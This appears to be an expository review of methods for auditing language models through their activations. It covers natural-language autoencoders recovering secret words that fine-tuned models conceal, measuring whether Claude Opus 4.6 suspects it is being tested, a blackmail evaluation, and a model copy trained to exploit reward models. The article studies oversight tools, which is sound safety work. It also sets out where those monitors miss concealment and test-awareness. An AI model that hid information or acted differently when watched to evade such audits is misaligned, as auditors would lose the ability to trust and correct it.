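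Training with this kind of reward made the NLA better at naming secrets it had never been rewarded for naming. In the grid for the seven test models, the average rate for a model's own word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, while mentions of other models' words mostly stayed below 2%. If the reward had simply taught the NLA to mention more everyday nouns, mentions of wrong words would have risen too.

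The average combines very different rates. "Flag" and "flame" remained rare even for the models that concealed them, so the other five words must have averaged close to 50%. Training also changed which words tended to appear regardless of a model's secret. Before training, "leaf" appeared in about 5% of explanations for every test model, but this tendency disappeared. After training, "snow" appeared in up to 12.6% of explanations for several models with other secrets. A background rate measured before training would therefore make "snow" look more distinctive than it was.

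The smaller gain for Gemma-3-12B came mainly from words that the NLA had already produced occasionally. The gain is probably real, because the rate of wrong-word mentions was at most 1%, but most secrets still went undetected.

Adding a penalty for wrong secret words did not help. The recovery rate for Qwen2.5-7B reached about 45% within 100 training steps and then declined. The explanations later shifted toward describing a guessing game. The researchers suggest that describing the game may have become the safer strategy once a wrong guess carried a penalty.

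For Qwen2.5-7B, even the successful training made words about concealment less frequent, by an average of nine percentage points across positions. An auditor would learn the secret more often but would learn less often that the model was hiding something. A high recovery rate for one kind of planted signal therefore does not carry over to another, especially if researchers have tuned the explainer on the first kind.

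### Measuring suspicion of a test

Researchers cannot plant a belief in a model as cleanly as a word, so to study whether Claude Opus 4.6 registers that it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues created conditions that should make that suspicion more or less likely. They explained the activations at 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, and flagged the transcript if the grading model judged that at least one explanation showed awareness of being tested.

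The grader agreed with the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations, which is a good result for single explanations. But the any-of-50 rule flags a transcript if even one of its 50 explanations is flagged, so the transcript rate is extremely sensitive to false positives. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of just 0.08%, or one explanation in about 1,200, would wrongly flag 4% of transcripts. A sample of 186 is too small to detect errors that rare. Even if the grader had made no false positives on the sample, its true rate could be as high as 1.6%, which would wrongly flag 55% of transcripts. The transcripts from ordinary use are therefore a much more important check than the 97% agreement.

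The first manipulation compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. On seven of the ten evaluations with a flag rate above 5%, the model never mentioned a test in its own output. In the second, the researchers subtracted the activations for a matched control prompt from those for a prompt about being tested. Adding this difference to the model's activations raised the flag rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate on all six. If the changes had no effect and the evaluations were independent, the probability of the three conditions falling in the predicted order on all six would be 1/6<sup>6</sup>, or about 1 in 47,000.

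The third manipulation made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic. The flag rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were within the noise.

The second manipulation gives the clearest result but supports a narrower claim than it seems to. The researchers inserted a representation of testing into the activations that the NLA then described, so the result shows that the NLA can detect this representation, much as it can detect a secret word. Evidence on whether the model forms the same representation on its own during an evaluation must come from the other two manipulations, where the inputs also differ in style and content.

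The method can also miss awareness that the model states outright. On an evaluation that tests whether the model will resort to blackmail, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA measurement detected that suspicion. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a short passage. If a signal is present at 1% of tokens, the sample misses it 61% of the time (0.99<sup>50</sup>). But explanations for tokens right next to the model's statement did not mention a test either, so sampling was not the only problem.

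### The noise floor

The noise floor rests on the 2 flagged transcripts out of 50 from ordinary coding work. For so few cases, the usual formula gives a 95% interval that extends below zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. With *p* = 0.04, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96, it is

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 1.1% to 13.5%

An exact method gives 0.5% to 13.7%. The 5% threshold lies well inside both ranges.

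Suppose an evaluation also has 50 transcripts. Three flags would put it above 5%, but three flags against two is no evidence of a difference. Under Fisher's exact test, which compares two small sets of counts, the evaluation would need eight flags, or 16%, for a one-sided *p*-value below 0.05. Evaluations with rates far above the floor do not have this problem.

Both flagged coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so they arguably should not count as noise. Excluding them still would not justify the threshold, because with no flags in the remaining 48 transcripts, the true rate could be as high as 6%. Narrowing the interval to roughly one point on either side of 4% would take about 1,500 transcripts of ordinary work.

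Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading the rates as absolute. If the grader flags 20% of transcripts, it does not follow that the model suspects a test in one transcript out of five. They recommend comparing rates between conditions instead. The uncertain floor matters less for these comparisons, as long as both conditions have the same kind of text, the same number of tokens and enough transcripts.

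### Repetition as evidence

Fraser-Taliante and colleagues found in a test that recurring claims are more often true. They used the NLA for Opus 4.6 to explain the last ten tokens of ordinary texts. For each claim about the text at the final token, they counted the earlier positions where it also appeared.

How much a recurrence should change a reader's mind depends on how often false claims recur. Suppose that 40% of claims are true, that a true claim has a 60% chance of appearing at another position, and that a false claim has a 30% chance. A claim that recurs once is then true with probability

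(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 57%

A second recurrence would raise this to 73% if it were independent of the first, and nine independent recurrences would make the claim almost certain. But neighboring activations come from nearly the same text and contain much of the same information. If the explainer misinterprets one, it will probably misinterpret the next in the same way, so ten mentions may provide little more evidence than one or two.

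Repetition can also come from the explainer. The word "book" recurred across positions and models that had nothing to do with books. An NLA that starts from false summaries can also keep making false claims of the same kind. Recurrence is most informative when the positions are far apart or come from different prompts, and when the word recurs much less often in the reference set.

The test covered only claims about the input text, because only those could be checked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the test does not show how often claims about the model's thinking are false. If "suspicion" recurs at eight positions, the finding about recurrence gives some reason to believe that the text contains something suspicious. Applying that finding to the model's own state is an extrapolation. The blackmail evaluation also shows that a true statement about the model may fail to recur even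 at neighboring tokens.

### Explainers that do not need the activations

A word can be true, distinctive and repeated without revealing anything about the model's internals. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first released September 2025) tested two methods that predate NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an ordinary language model, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations. The test questions were about facts related to the input, such as the currency of a country mentioned in it.

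For comparison, the researchers gave the same language model the input text and the question but no activations. Averaged over six kinds of question, it answered correctly 64% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B, the same as LIT and above the 38% for Patchscopes. For Ministral-8B, accuracy was 68% with the text alone, 61% with LIT and 27% with Patchscopes. A good score on these questions is therefore not evidence that a method has found anything beyond the text.

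In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This method matched LIT on most question types when it used the activations of all the tokens. An explainer could likewise recover the text and then add background knowledge of the subject.

To find out whose knowledge the answers reflected, the researchers invented people and trained the target model on their biographies. In the first version, the facts fitted stereotypes suggested by the names. LIT named the correct country for 72% of the people, but a model that had never learned the biographies got 36% from the names alone. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and LIT's score fell to 3%. Its answers fitted the original, stereotypical facts better than the ones the target model had learned.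 In the third version, the people and facts were fantasy inventions, and LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes.

The reverse experiment, in which the explainer had learned the invented biographies and the target model had not, is even more worrying for keyword summaries. LIT still produced the invented facts for 12% to 45% of questions, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers may have been correct by chance. But the target model had never encountered the made-up words, so the explainer must have supplied those words.

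The audit of the Claude Haiku 3.5 copy that exploited reward models has the same weakness. The copy's training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward-model biases, and NLA explanations sometimes named this study even for generic prompts. The NLA's own training texts did not include these documents, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the NLA from the altered model and acknowledge that it began with implicit knowledge of the study. The explanations still led the auditors to the right answer, but they are weaker evidence about a particular activation because the study's name could have come from the NLA's weights rather than from the activation.

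Li and colleagues tested only models with about eight billion parameters and did not test NLAs. An NLA receives no question, so a question can't suggest an answer to it, but it could still add its own knowledge to an explanation.

### Accurate descriptions of untrained networks

Feature descriptions have a related problem, since even an untrained network, such as the random copy of GPT-2, can have features with accurate descriptions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies of them with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the feature.

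The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters, and differed more clearly for the smallest models. In a further control, each occurrence of a token received a fresh random vector, so the network had no consistent input to respond to. Scores fell to near chance, so the procedure was not giving everything a high score.

Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, whereas features of trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A keyword list full of individual words and spelling patterns is therefore weaker evidence of learning than one with themes that cover many different words. This inference still needs a direct test, because Heap and colleagues measured the tokens that activated each feature, not the vocabulary of the descriptions.

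### Predicting behavior with and without the tools

A practical test is whether explanations help someone predict what a model will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system that looks for unexpected behavior in ordinary transcripts. For each case, an agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behavior still occurs. In one case, Google's Gemma made a coding error because a function had misleading parameter names.

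In these experiments, the answers are known without anyone planting a signal. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript, a behavior and one proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behavior. In some runs, it could also query the model's activations up to five times through an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools led to better predictions than the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predicting models, and attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better did not change it.

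The tools sometimes helped. For the coding error, the NLA output included "a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. But other outputs lacked the relevant information or misled the predictor, and the gains and losses canceled out. Karvonen and colleagues found that the outputs usually included both the behavior and the relevant part of the prompt, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never contained a statement that one caused the other. A keyword list is even less suited to this task because it discards the sentences that might have connected the two.

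Most of the behaviors were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story. Representations of more sophisticated behavior, such as deceiving a grader, may be easier to detect. The test also did not measure what a model believed, which auditors often want to know. The researchers still consider the tools valuable for such questions, but advise treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive. They also note that most published case studies do not report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

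### What the secret words can answer

The secret-word experiments partly counter this evidence. The user's message is the same whether the model is hiding "moon", "ship" or "snow", so a reader cannot infer the word from it. The NLA could not have memorized the answer either, since it was built for the original model. The word therefore had to come from the fine-tuned model's activations.

This also fits with the history of the three tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested, which they chose because each had helped in earlier audits of fine-tuned models. Activations are most useful when they contain information that the transcript does not, and a concealed word is an extreme example.

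But secret words are an easy case because they are common English words and the fine-tuning had a single narrow purpose that affected the whole conversation. The invented biographies required the explainer to recover a particular fact about a particular person. Missing vocabulary could explain the failure on fantasy facts, but LIT also did poorly on the shuffled facts, which used ordinary words. No one has yet tested NLAs on the same biographies, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the task.

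The design is also hard to repeat on an ordinary model, because the model's NLA is usually a copy of it and shares its knowledge, and there is no otherwise identical model without the suspected trait. For a fine-tuned model, an auditor can come much closer to the design by using the original model's NLA and comparing its words for that model with its words for copies fine-tuned differently.
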